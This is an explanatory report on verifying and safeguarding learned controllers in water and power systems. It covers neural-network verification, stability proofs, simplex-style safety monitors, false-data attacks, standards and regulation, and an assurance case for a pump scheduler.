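Neural-network verification takes a range for each input and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. Suppose a very small policy sets a valve using two scaled sensor readings:

u = max(0, 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

If x<sub>1</sub> lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x<sub>1</sub> lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If x<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting it leaves at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both bounds are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and u always lies between 1.2 and 1.8.

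These limits hold for false readings too, as long as the readings stay in their ranges. But if an attacker reports x<sub>1</sub> as 0.2 while x<sub>2</sub> is 0.5, then 2x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is −0.1 and the valve closes. The proof is still correct because it doesn't cover a reading of 0.2. A check that rejects readings outside the proven range would prevent this, provided the plant can keep running safely without the rejected reading.

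Real policies have many layers, so calculating the range of each neuron in turn often gives limits that are correct but too wide to be useful. For example, if x lies between 1 and 2, then x − max(0, x) is always zero. But a calculation that uses only the range of each term, which is 1 to 2 for both, gives a difference anywhere from −1 to 1.

The verifier α,β-CROWN avoids much of this loss by bounding each step with straight-line functions of the inputs, so that matching terms can cancel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply it to controllers. Some error remains because a straight line cannot follow the corner in max(0, z). If z runs from −1 to 1, the tightest line above the curve is ½(z + 1), which equals 0.5 at z = 0, where the true value is 0. When the bounds are too loose to show whether a property holds,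 the verifier splits the problem into smaller ranges and bounds each one. Splitting at z = 0 removes the error in this example, because max(0, z) is straight on either side.

A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once, but there can be far more than that. Halving the range of every input to the 103-input pump policy would create 2<sup>103</sup>, or about 10<sup>31</sup>, pieces. The program therefore has to choose its cuts carefully, and it may still run out of time and return "unknown". It may also find an input that breaks the limit. Engineers can treat that input as an attack and fix the weakness before anyone exploits it.

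In the voltage-control experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the false data within about 5 per cent. Verifying the controller over that range would have been useful, because a proof would bound how far any such attack, including one nobody had found, could move the controller's output in one step.

### Proofs for power networks

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) introduced these methods to power systems. It checked neural networks that classify a grid's condition as safe or unsafe, on grids of up to 162 nodes. Verifying networks that choose generator settings was much harder. According to *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023), an earlier method took up to five hours even on small grids.

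Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, have since calculated limits on the size of violations for grids of 57 to 793 nodes. Their main networks predict every voltage from the demand at each node, and the researchers use those voltages to calculate generator output and line flows. They trained one version of each network normally and another with a penalty for poor worst-case limits. To find a limit, they used the verifier to check whether a violation could exceed a certain size, then repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes until time ran out.

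The table shows how far voltages could go outside their permitted range, as a percentage of nominal voltage. "Tests" gives the largest violation in 5,000 sampled cases, and "proof" gives the limit that no case in the input range can exceed.

| Grid nodes | Neurons in each of 3 layers | Time limit | Normal training: tests | Normal training: proof | Penalised training: tests | Penalised training: proof |
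|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 100 s | 0 | 344 | 0 | 13 |
| 118 | 100 | 100 s | 3 | 132 | 2 | 38 |
| 300 | 150 | 300 s | 13 | 273 | 8 | 37 |
| 793 | 250 | 300 s | 1 | 5,300 | 5 | 35 |

On the largest grid, a test found a violation of 5 per cent by the specially trained network, and the proof guarantees that none exceeds 35 per cent. That limit is too high for operating a grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may have to come down before wide use. They describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for large networks of this kind, meaning that they calculated a limit for every constraint. Most of those limits still allow violations. The clearest success is on the 57-node grid, where the proof rules out overloaded lines.

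The improvement from 5,300 to 35 per cent also overstates how much safer the network became. No grid could run at 53 times its nominal voltage, so the larger figure mostly reflects a loose mathematical bound. In tests on that grid, the network trained with the penalty had a larger violation than the one trained without it. The penalty clearly made the network easier to verify, which is valuable, but how much it improved the network's behaviour is less clear. It also lengthened training from 20 hours to 28.

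A second design predicts only the generators' power and voltage settings. Its proven voltage violations at the generators are much smaller, between 0 and 10 per cent. But a separate program calculates the line flows and the remaining voltages, and the verifier could not analyse that program, so the stronger guarantee covers less of the grid.

All of these limits assume that demand at each node is between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. They also apply to only one grid layout, so an operator would need a new proof after a line went out of service. The limits also depend on accurate demand figures. If an attacker reports 70 per cent demand when the real figure is 95 per cent, the proof covers the settings that the network outputs for 70 per cent, but not their effect on the real grid.

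*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) found that a neural network's predictions were worst at the boundaries of its training range, so an attacker would benefit from pushing readings towards the edge of the proven range. The guaranteed worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst that conventional methods had found. Training on a wider range than the network will face in use reduced the problem, and is an easy precaution for any learned controller.

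Some researchers rely on proofs for small systems and on tests for larger ones. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) takes this approach with a method for assessing grid stability, and argues that the method's validity on medium-sized systems is then "almost assured". That may be good enough for random disturbances, but an attacker would look for cases where the method fails.

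### Proving that a control loop settles

Control engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove where a system will end up after many decisions, which a limit on a single decision does not show. The function, V, measures how far the system is from its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V shrinks at every step from every point in a region except the target itself, and the system stays in that region, the system must settle at the target.

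In the earlier feedback model, where the next deviation is g × d, V = d² is a suitable choice. It shrinks whenever g lies between −1 and 1, because its next value is g²d². For a learned controller, Li and colleagues use the verifier to check that V shrinks throughout a range of conditions. Their introductory example has only two state variables.

Voltage control is a good candidate for this approach because engineers understand its physics well. Inverters can raise or lower the local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering net energy. For a single inverter, a common rule gives

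next v = (1 − Xk) × v

where v is the voltage deviation, k is how strongly the inverter responds, and X is how much its reactive power changes the voltage. The deviation dies out if Xk is between 0 and 2.

A learned controller can replace the fixed k with a curve, as long as the curve is never too steep. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) builds this restriction into the neural network, so training cannot produce a controller that breaks it. In simulation, average cost was 18 per cent lower than with the best linear controller, while training without the restriction could produce unstable controllers. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also builds stability into training.

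A limit on steepness has a security benefit too. If the slope never exceeds L, a reading that is wrong by ε can change the output by at most L × ε. This bound answers the objection that learned controllers have no known limit on their response to small false readings.

*Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (Dong and Cui, 2026) describes inverters that keep learning in service. Each inverter adjusts its own k using only its own voltage record, so there is no communication link for an attacker to use. After each adjustment, the program forces k back within fixed limits. An attacker who poisoned the voltage record could push k to those limits but no further. This is better protection than most systems that learn in service have.

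The limits on k are safe only for the grid they were designed for. If X is 0.5 and k is 3, each deviation is −0.5 times the previous one, so the deviations soon die out. If someone reroutes the supply through a longer line that doubles X to 1, the multiplier becomes −2 and the deviation doubles in size at every step. Dong and Cui also assume a network without loops, a linear approximation of the power flow, and steady real power while an inverter collects its data.

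A stable control loop can still settle at the wrong value, as with the tank whose level ended up half a metre too low. If a voltage reading is always 4 per cent too low, the controller holds the real voltage about 4 per cent too high, and the proof of stability is still valid.

Lyapunov methods are also hard to extend beyond such well-understood tasks. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says their use is limited because designers need to know a suitable function in advance and because the methods work poorly under several complex constraints at once. Both problems arise with a policy that switches lines across a whole grid.

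### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can also add a safety filter, which blocks or corrects unsafe commands regardless of their source, so that they don't have to prove anything about the learned policy. One well-established version, the simplex architecture, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches control of the plant between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the design to the problem of safely testing and updating new controllers on critical equipment.

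Suppose a tank overflows at 4.0 metres, its level can rise by at most 0.2 metres a minute, and the inflow takes three minutes to stop after a shut-off command. The level can still rise by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 metres after the command, so the monitor must hand over to the simple controller, which shuts off the inflow, at

4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4 metres

Below that level, the learned policy can run the pump without restriction. The engineer needs to know how fast the tank fills and how long the flow takes to stop, but not the policy's parameters. The overflow protection would therefore still work after the policy was retrained, or even if an attacker replaced it.

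The guarantee depends on those two numbers being correct. If an intruder starts a second pump and the water rises by 0.3 metres a minute, the level goes up 0.9 metres during the shut-off and the tank overflows. The calculation also assumes continuous monitoring. A monitor that checks once a minute has to allow for another 0.2 metres of rise between checks, so it has to act at 3.2 metres.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate version for a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network with four layers of 128 neurons controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3 per cent of its target. The fallback was a conventional controller.

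The monitor uses a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe condition. The designers prove that once h is positive, the conventional controller keeps it from becoming negative. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts h one step ahead under the network's proposed action and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It hands control to the conventional controller if the result is zero or less, or if the system is too close to the edge of the region where the error calculation is valid.

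The researchers searched for small changes that would make the network choose a dangerous action. Starting from 100,000 conditions in each of three microgrid configurations, they found 8, 6 and 5 such changes. The network on its own broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases, while the simplex design prevented every violation.

The monitor also avoided stepping in much earlier than necessary. When a deliberately bad controller kept raising the voltage, the monitor took over about three steps, or 10 milliseconds, before the limit. Avoiding early takeovers matters because the network was the better controller in normal use. In the simplest configuration, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the conventional controller.

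In the original simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently after a handover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the learned controller return, and Damare and colleagues also allow this. In their tests, it usually returned within 0.07 seconds. Such a quick return is convenient after a passing disturbance but riskier during an attack, because whatever misled the learned controller may still be present. A waterworks could reasonably require a person to approve the return.

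The proof assumes an accurate model of the microgrid, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and other uncertainty to later work. The tests appear to start the simulated microgrid in each dangerous condition, so the monitor receives true data. They are good evidence that the design keeps a bad decision by the neural network from causing harm, but they do not cover an attacker who also deceives the monitor.

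### When the safeguard shares the error

A monitor that reads the same false measurement as the controller may never act. Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.7 metres too low, and the monitor acts at a reading of 3.4 metres. When the water reaches the rim at 4.0 metres, the sensor reads 3.3. The water cannot rise any further, so the monitor never acts and the tank keeps overflowing until someone notices.

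Lowering the handover level to 2.7 metres would allow for this error, but an attacker who can subtract 0.7 metres from a reading can probably subtract 1.4. A float switch at 3.4 metres, wired directly to the pump's shut-off circuit, is a better solution because the water lifts the float regardless of the sensor's reading.

Safety engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables several protections. IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires designers to assess whether such failures could affect both the ordinary controls and the protection. The related standard IEC 61508 describes a way to estimate their effect using β, the share of failures that affect several channels together.

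If a controller and its safeguard each fail on one occasion in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one occasion in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures affect both, β is 0.1 and they fail together on about one occasion in 1,000 (0.1 × 1/100), ten times as often. If an attacker falsifies a sensor that both use, every failure this causes affects both, so the safeguard gives no protection against it.

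Security therefore requires protection that does not depend on any data, network or supplier that the same attacker could compromise. The table applies this requirement to the tank.

| What the controller and safeguard share | How an attacker could defeat both | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Report a false level | A float switch |
| Plant network | Alter readings or block the stop command | Direct wiring to the pump |
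| PLC or server | Replace the program that contains both | A separate device that nobody can reprogram remotely |
| Supplier | Send a malicious update to both | Protection with no connection to that supplier |
| Simulator | Falsify the filling rate used to design both | Timing the filling and shut-off on the real tank |

Some of these weaknesses have already appeared in practice. In 2026, intruders disabled shutdown and alarm logic on PLCs. Researchers also found a way to install their own firmware on Sungrow inverters, which would presumably have let them bypass any limit programmed into the original firmware. In both cases, a second copy of the safeguard on the same kind of device would have had the same weakness.

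A device that attackers can't reach can still fail. Floats stick and wires corrode, often without anyone noticing until the device has to work. Staff need to lift the float from time to time and check that the pump stops, which adds up to considerable work for a utility with 50 tanks.

### What protection costs

Every safety margin reduces usable capacity. If the tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, stopping at 3.4 metres leaves 120 cubic metres of storage unused. The learned policy may have been bought to use that storage when electricity is cheap.

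*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) acknowledges that the simple controller is often less efficient as well. Better mathematics can reduce the loss, as in the 2021 voltage-control study, where optimising the steepness limits cut average cost by about 5 per cent compared with one uniform limit. The utility also has to maintain both controllers and keep its staff familiar with the one that rarely runs.

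False trips are another drawback. A monitor that checks a tank once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If one check in a million wrongly stops the pump, a single site has a false trip about every two years, and a utility with 100 sites has about one a week. Damare and colleagues saw no false handovers in their comparison runs, but the 300 ten-second runs covered only 50 minutes of operation.

Adding float switches can reduce missed trips or false trips, depending on how they are connected. Suppose each switch fails to act one time in 100 and trips falsely once in ten years, independently of the others.

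| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| Two switches, either stops the pump | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 5 years |
| Two switches, both must agree | About 1 in 50 | Very rare |
| Three switches, two must agree | About 1 in 3,400 | Very rare |

Three switches are a good compromise if the extra hardware is affordable. But they protect against tampering only if an attacker cannot reach two of them by the same route.

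An attacker may also want to cause a trip. If the monitor uses a networked sensor, an attacker who raises the reading by 0.7 metres can make the monitor stop the pump at a true level of 2.7 metres, and the town could run short of water at the morning peak. Stopping is also not always safe. If a sewage pump stops, the street can flood, so a sewage station needs a fallback controller that keeps pumping.

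On the grid, the established safeguards can disrupt supply even when they work as intended. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) say in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* that the standard load-shedding schemes for low voltage usually disconnect a massive amount of demand inefficiently, and they propose safer learned controllers for the task. A sensible compromise would be to let the learned controller act first and keep the old scheme, with its own voltage measurements, as a backup in case the learned one fails. The threshold for the backup would have to trigger it early enough to work.

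### Harm within every local limit

Some dangerous actions do not break any limit at a single site. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can easily clamp a generator's setpoint to its permitted range, but line flows and most voltages depend on the whole grid. A set of generator outputs can therefore pass every individual check and still overload a line between the generators.

The same problem arises when one supplier controls many small devices. Suppose 900 batteries are each delivering 5 megawatts, and each is allowed to stop at any time. An attacker could stop them all at once using commands that each battery's local filter should accept, and the grid would lose 4.5 gigawatts. Forescout's report on solar inverters treated a sudden imbalance of that size as enough to force disconnections in Europe.

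Limiting how fast each battery can change its output would help. If each took ten minutes to stop, the grid would lose 0.45 gigawatts a minute, and other generators would have time to respond. But the same limit would slow the batteries when the grid needs their power quickly after a power station fails. The limit would also have to be kept where the battery supplier's updates could not change it.

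The grid operator can limit the combined output of many sites, but only if it has measurements that do not come from the supplier. Relays across the grid are a more independent last line of defence. They measure the frequency directly and disconnect customers when it falls too low, without waiting for instructions. They could prevent the loss of all those batteries from causing a general blackout, but some customers would still lose power.

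## What standards require and what testing can show

A utility's managers have to decide how much testing, proof and independent protection is enough before a learned controller runs their pumps or generators. Official documents only partly settle this, because the most specific advice on AI in industrial plants is voluntary and most of the rules that bind utilities predate learned controllers.

### The advice of nine agencies

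The guidance CISA and eight other agencies issued in December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on the subject. In it, CISA tells owners to check whether established technology would do the job before considering AI. NSA (2025), one of the eight, advises integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If the software updates control logic, operators should add points where a person steps in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Running a pump scheduler in a closed loop goes against this advice, but the advice doesn't prohibit it.

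CISA recommends a mechanism for switching each process from the software to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for using it. It also recommends that operators log the software's decisions under a separate identity, so investigators can tell its commands from a person's. Where plant data must reach business networks, CISA prefers one-way transfers through audited storage.

CISA advises operators to begin with quick, rough tests on equipment built for testing. More realistic tests follow, including hardware-in-the-loop tests like those in PLCBench. Operators should try the software in the working plant only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, and CISA leaves them to decide what is sufficient. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can produce plausible but false answers.

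In a worked example in the guidance, a fictional operator wants software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, but does not specify how much tampering the software must withstand. The operator sets numerical targets for success, such as 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. For safety and security, it requires protected data, a log of access to the data, network load below 80 per cent and few false alarms. A utility that copied this example could tell whether the product had saved enough money, but would have no criterion for deciding whether it had passed a security test.

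Following the agencies' document is voluntary. CISA acknowledges that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require. It refers operators to general AI security documents from ETSI, a European standards body, and advises them to judge how far these apply to OT.

Operators may already have gone beyond the advice. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among operational AI deployments, 26 per cent could write data or commands to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26 per cent, so the true share could be between about a quarter and about half.

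That is far more than the two published closed-loop installations would suggest. The survey does not show that all these systems act without human approval, and "AI" may include software that was not trained on data. But an operator who does not know whether software can send commands cannot ensure that a person approves them. Help Net Security attributes the uncertainty to divided responsibility. One company supplies the AI, another hosts it and a third makes the control equipment, and none of them documents what the combination can do.

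### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST may fill part of the gap in standards. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), published in January, proposed new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning for the agency's OT security guide. The notice NIST sent out with the draft in September lists the main changes, including asset management, network monitoring and the protection of system management functions. AI is not on the list, though a short list may leave out smaller additions.

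NIST SP 800-82 binds few utilities. Parts of it may be mandatory for federal bodies, while private operators can use it as a reference, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT systems*.

A separate NIST project is closer to what a buyer of a learned controller needs. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced a profile that will apply NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for managing AI risks, to critical infrastructure. They plan to cover resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. One of their examples is plant-monitoring software that developers harden against hostile inputs and that operators watch for conditions outside its verified range. A tank operator could make this measurable by requiring the supplier to list the levels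 and flows for which it has tested the policy. The note sets no requirements, and Sheh and Stanley ask industry to help write them.

ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", with the same legal meaning. Searches for later US documents may therefore need the new term.

### The rules that can bind a utility

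Four sets of rules come closer to imposing a duty on energy and water operators or their suppliers.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443, international standards for industrial security | Companies whose contracts or regulators require it | Security controls suited to the expected attacker |
| CIP standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability body | Owners and operators of the main US power grid | Access control, records of software changes, vulnerability assessments, supplier checks |
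| America's Water Infrastructure Act (2018) | US community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment that includes computer systems, and an emergency plan, both reviewed every five years |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems | Risk management, human oversight, logging, robustness and cybersecurity |

IEC 62443 has four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled, highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. These levels grade the controls around the software, such as authentication and encryption, so a well-protected server could still run a policy that overreacts to small false readings. However, two of the standard's system requirements are useful for learned controllers. The system must be able to check the content of inputs that affect the process, and to put its outputs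 in a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation.

US regulators can fine companies that violate the CIP standards. The standards cover a computer system if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A learned policy that switches transmission lines would clearly qualify. A program that forecasts the next day's demand might not, although a low forecast could leave too few generators ready in the morning. Companies must control changes to covered software, presumably including retraining a model, but the standards don't require them to test how a learned policy responds to false data. The standards also exclude most local distribution networks, where learned voltage controllers like the one Chung and Zhang hardened would operate.

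American water utilities have lighter duties. The 2018 act requires a utility to assess its risks and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has done so, but it sets no minimum security controls. In 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, then withdrew the instruction after three states and two water associations challenged it in court. The act does not require utilities to test a learned pump controller against an attacker before installing it.

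A binding requirement may not produce the evidence it calls for. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports that US civilian agencies had until September 2024 to list their networked OT and similar devices. Government auditors later found that only 7 of the 22 agencies they reviewed had fully complied. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian agencies but not to private operators, so whether a utility keeps such a list depends on its managers or its state regulator.

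### Whether Europe's law covers a pump scheduler

The EU AI Act has the most relevant requirements. High-risk systems must have suitable protection against poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for those used in critical infrastructure.

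A cost-saving pump scheduler might be exempt from these duties. An explanatory passage in the act's 2024 text describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, software that runs the pumps may not be high-risk, even though software that monitors the pressure is. The act's formal definition is broader and includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A scheduler that could drain a town's only tank seems to fit that definition, so a cautious supplier would treat it as high-risk.

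For this category of system, the act lets suppliers assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. A utility should therefore ask for the test results as well as the supplier's declaration.

Waiting for clearer rules can also raise costs. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that safeguards have to come before infrastructure depends on AI, because later changes may be prohibitively expensive. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities are still struggling with the results. The comparison fits a small waterworks, where keeping the old level controller costs little when the new one arrives, but rebuilding it ten years later, after the people who understood it have retired, could cost a lot.

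### How much a clean record can prove

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets numerical targets for equipment whose failure could hurt people. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits the rate of dangerous failures for a safety function that operates continuously. The table shows how long such a system would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate each limit with 95 per cent confidence.

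| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 10<sup>−5</sup> | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | Below 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | Below 10<sup>−7</sup> | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | Below 10<sup>−8</sup> | 300 million | 34,200 |

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To show that the rate is below 10<sup>−6</sup>, the record has to be so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

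e<sup>−0.000001 × T</sup> = 0.05

This gives T = 3.0 million hours, or 342 years for a single plant. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 540 years.

A pump scheduler is not usually a safety function, so the standard may not apply to it, but the calculation still shows that a few years without a dangerous failure prove little. Four such years, or about 35,000 hours, would show with the same confidence only that the rate is below one in 11,700 hours. The ENEOS record is about four years long, so it is compatible with a rate of one dangerous failure about every 16 months.

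In principle, 342 plants could together collect the evidence in a year, but only if they ran the same policy under similar conditions. A supplier that trains a separate policy for each town has only a short record for each policy.

The regular updates that CISA recommends shorten the record further. A policy that engineers replace every three months never accumulates more than 2,190 hours, which is only enough to rule out failures more frequent than about one a month. Engineers need evidence to claim that most of the old record remains relevant after a small update, since a small change in a network's parameters can alter its output on inputs nobody has tested.

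Simulation can cover three million hours of operation much faster than testing at the plant, but the result applies only to the simulated plant. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant would take about four months on one computer, or 30 hours on 100 computers. If a valve on the real plant sticks once in 100,000 hours and the simulator's designers did not include this fault, the simulation would miss the roughly 30 stuck valves expected in three million hours of real operation.

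Engineers working to IEC 61508 do not normally rely on such records for new software. They apply the failure rates mainly to random hardware faults, and for software they require a disciplined process of specification, design and checking. A trained policy is difficult to fit into that process because no engineer wrote down its rule. The standard's 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

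Demanding less of the learned scheduler is more realistic. Three years without a dangerous schedule would support a claim of fewer than one such schedule a year. As a backup, the utility could install three independent float switches, any two of which stop the pump, and which together miss about one overflow in 3,400. An overflow caused by the scheduler would then happen less than once in 3,400 years, or about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times an hour, well within the SIL 2 limit. The utility would also need evidence that the switches work. Showing that a single switch fails less than one time in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure, which a utility with 50 similar tanks could complete in a year by testing each float every two months.

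### Why failure-free hours say little about an attacker

All these calculations assume that dangerous conditions arise by chance. If a policy has one dangerous combination of readings, and that combination occurs once in ten million hours, the policy's rate of dangerous failure is a tenth of the SIL 2 limit. An attacker who can falsify those readings can create the combination without waiting for it to occur, and the 342-year record would probably not reveal the weakness.

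For deliberate harm, a more useful sum is

harmful attacks per hour = attempts per hour × share of attempts that succeed

A plant that faces one serious attempt every ten years faces 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> attempts an hour. Harmful attacks then stay below 10<sup>−6</sup> an hour only if fewer than about 9 per cent of attempts succeed. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 33 independent attempts without a success, which seems much easier than running a plant for 342 years.

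But the 33 attempts would have to resemble a real attacker's. Thirty-three runs of the same program with slightly different settings are closer to one attempt than to 33. Real attackers also learn from each other, so once one finds a method that works, the share of successful attempts can jump from near zero to near one. The rate of attempts can change just as suddenly. For example, more than 30 water systems in Minnesota were victims of attacks in a single week of July 2026.

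### What each kind of test adds

In red-teaming, skilled testers attack a system with its owner's permission. CISA recommends regular red-teaming of AI in plants. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but how much a failed attack shows depends on who tried and how hard. "The red team found nothing" could describe an afternoon's work by two people with a standard scanning tool, or six months' work by specialists with a copy of the policy. A buyer should ask how much time, what access and which tools the testers had, and which attacks they tried.

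The owner can also measure how thorough the testers are by planting weaknesses. If engineers plant ten in a test copy of the scheduler, the red team might find eight of them along with four genuine ones. If the genuine weaknesses are as hard to find as the planted ones, the team has found about 80 per cent of the genuine ones, so roughly one remains. That estimate is probably too low, because engineers can only plant weaknesses they can think of, and these are probably easier to find. Even so, a team that finds only three of the ten planted weaknesses has clearly not searched well enough.

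Hardware-in-the-loop tests show how real devices respond to a bad schedule. If the scheduler sends a real PLC a target level of 4.5 metres for a tank that overflows at 4.0, the PLC should reject it. If engineers unplug the scheduler's network cable, the PLC should return to its level rule within a set time instead of continuing to follow the last instruction. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends placing four checks between an AI system and a controller, according to Help Net Security. The checks reject values beyond equipment limits, cap the speed of changes, flag unusual values and require a person's approval for safety-related changes. Engineers can test all four on the actual device before any water moves.

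A test in a simulator cannot show whether the simulated pipes behave like the town's real pipes. An old main might burst under a pressure change that causes no damage in the simulator.

A trial in advisory mode tests the scheduler on the real plant, with its sticky valves and drifting sensors, while people keep control. A scheduler that makes a recommendation every 15 minutes produces about 17,500 of them in six months, the length of the trial at Yokkaichi. Engineers can examine every case in which the operators disagreed with it. The trial should include the hardest season, since running only from April to September would not test the scheduler when pipes freeze.

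Operators reject the worst recommendations during the trial, so the tank seldom reaches the conditions that the policy would have created alone. The first months of automatic control are therefore partly an experiment, even after a long trial. Operators also learn little about attacks from the trial unless someone stages them.

Supervisors can also use the trial to measure how often reviewers catch harmful recommendations, a figure missing from most claims that a human is in the loop. In a training exercise away from the live controls, they could mix 50 harmful recommendations with several hundred ordinary ones. If staff accept 10 of the 50, review stops at most 80 per cent of harmful recommendations, and probably less on a night shift, when nobody expects a test.

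### An assurance case for one pump scheduler

An assurance case combines such results in a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Suppose an imaginary town has one hilltop tank, which has a floor area of 200 square metres and overflows when the water is 4.0 metres deep. The utility wants to use a learned scheduler instead of a rule based on the tank level. The overall claim in its assurance case might be, "For the next 12 months, this version of the scheduler will not make a loss of supply or an overflow more likely than it was under the level rule."

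The claim needs a threat model. Here the attacker can copy the policy and falsify the demand forecast, the price feed or one level sensor, but cannot reprogram the PLC or enter the pumping station. After the attacks of 2026, the assumption that the attacker cannot reprogram the PLC is the weakest part of the case. The utility has to support it with separate evidence, for example by showing that no PLC or forgotten modem accepts connections from the internet.

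| Claim | Evidence to demand | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler saves enough to justify the added risk | Energy costs in weeks assigned at random to the scheduler or the level rule | Tariffs may change |
| False data do no more harm than under the level rule | Simulated attacks designed separately for each controller, then a red team with a copy of the policy | Attacks nobody tried, errors in the simulator |
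| No schedule takes the tank below 2.0 metres or above 3.4 | Hardware-in-the-loop tests of the PLC's limits, tests of float switches on the real tank | The PLC may trust a false level reading |
| Staff can restore level control within three hours | Timed drills, including one at night | Several sites may fail at once |
| The policy in service is the one that engineers tested | Comparison of its file with a trusted copy | Someone may have tampered with it before the tests |

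The 2.0-metre limit is based on the three hours staff need to respond when the pumps stop. If the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour at peak demand, the level falls by half a metre an hour without pumping, or 1.5 metres in three hours. If the outlet needs at least half a metre of water above the floor, the level must be at least 2.0 metres when the pumps stop.

The town would use 6,000 cubic metres at the peak rate over an unattended weekend of about 60 hours, far more than the tank's 800. The scheduler should therefore control the pumps only while someone on call can reach the station within three hours.

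The utility should set two pass criteria for the claim about false data before testing starts. First, the worst attack found against the scheduler should do no more harm than the worst found against the level rule. This is too weak on its own, because one false reading made a level rule overflow a tank in the BATADAL simulation, and a scheduler that did equally badly would pass. Second, the tank should stay between 2.0 and 3.4 metres under every attack in the threat model.

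Water researchers have not yet produced the evidence for this claim, but the utility could run the comparison on its own network model. Until it does, the case supports advisory use, provided operators have a second water-level reading to check, but not automatic control.

If the scheduler later passes and gets control of the pumps, the case should state in advance what would end that authority.

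| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The measured level changes by 20 centimetres more or less in an hour than the flow meters imply | The PLC returns to the level rule at once, using a separate sensor |
| The policy's file differs from the trusted copy, or the supplier reports a break-in | Staff return to the level rule and disconnect the scheduler |
| Staff take more than three hours in a drill, or nobody is on call | The scheduler may only advise |
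| Engineers retrain the policy, replace a pump or change a data feed | The scheduler may only advise until they repeat the affected tests |
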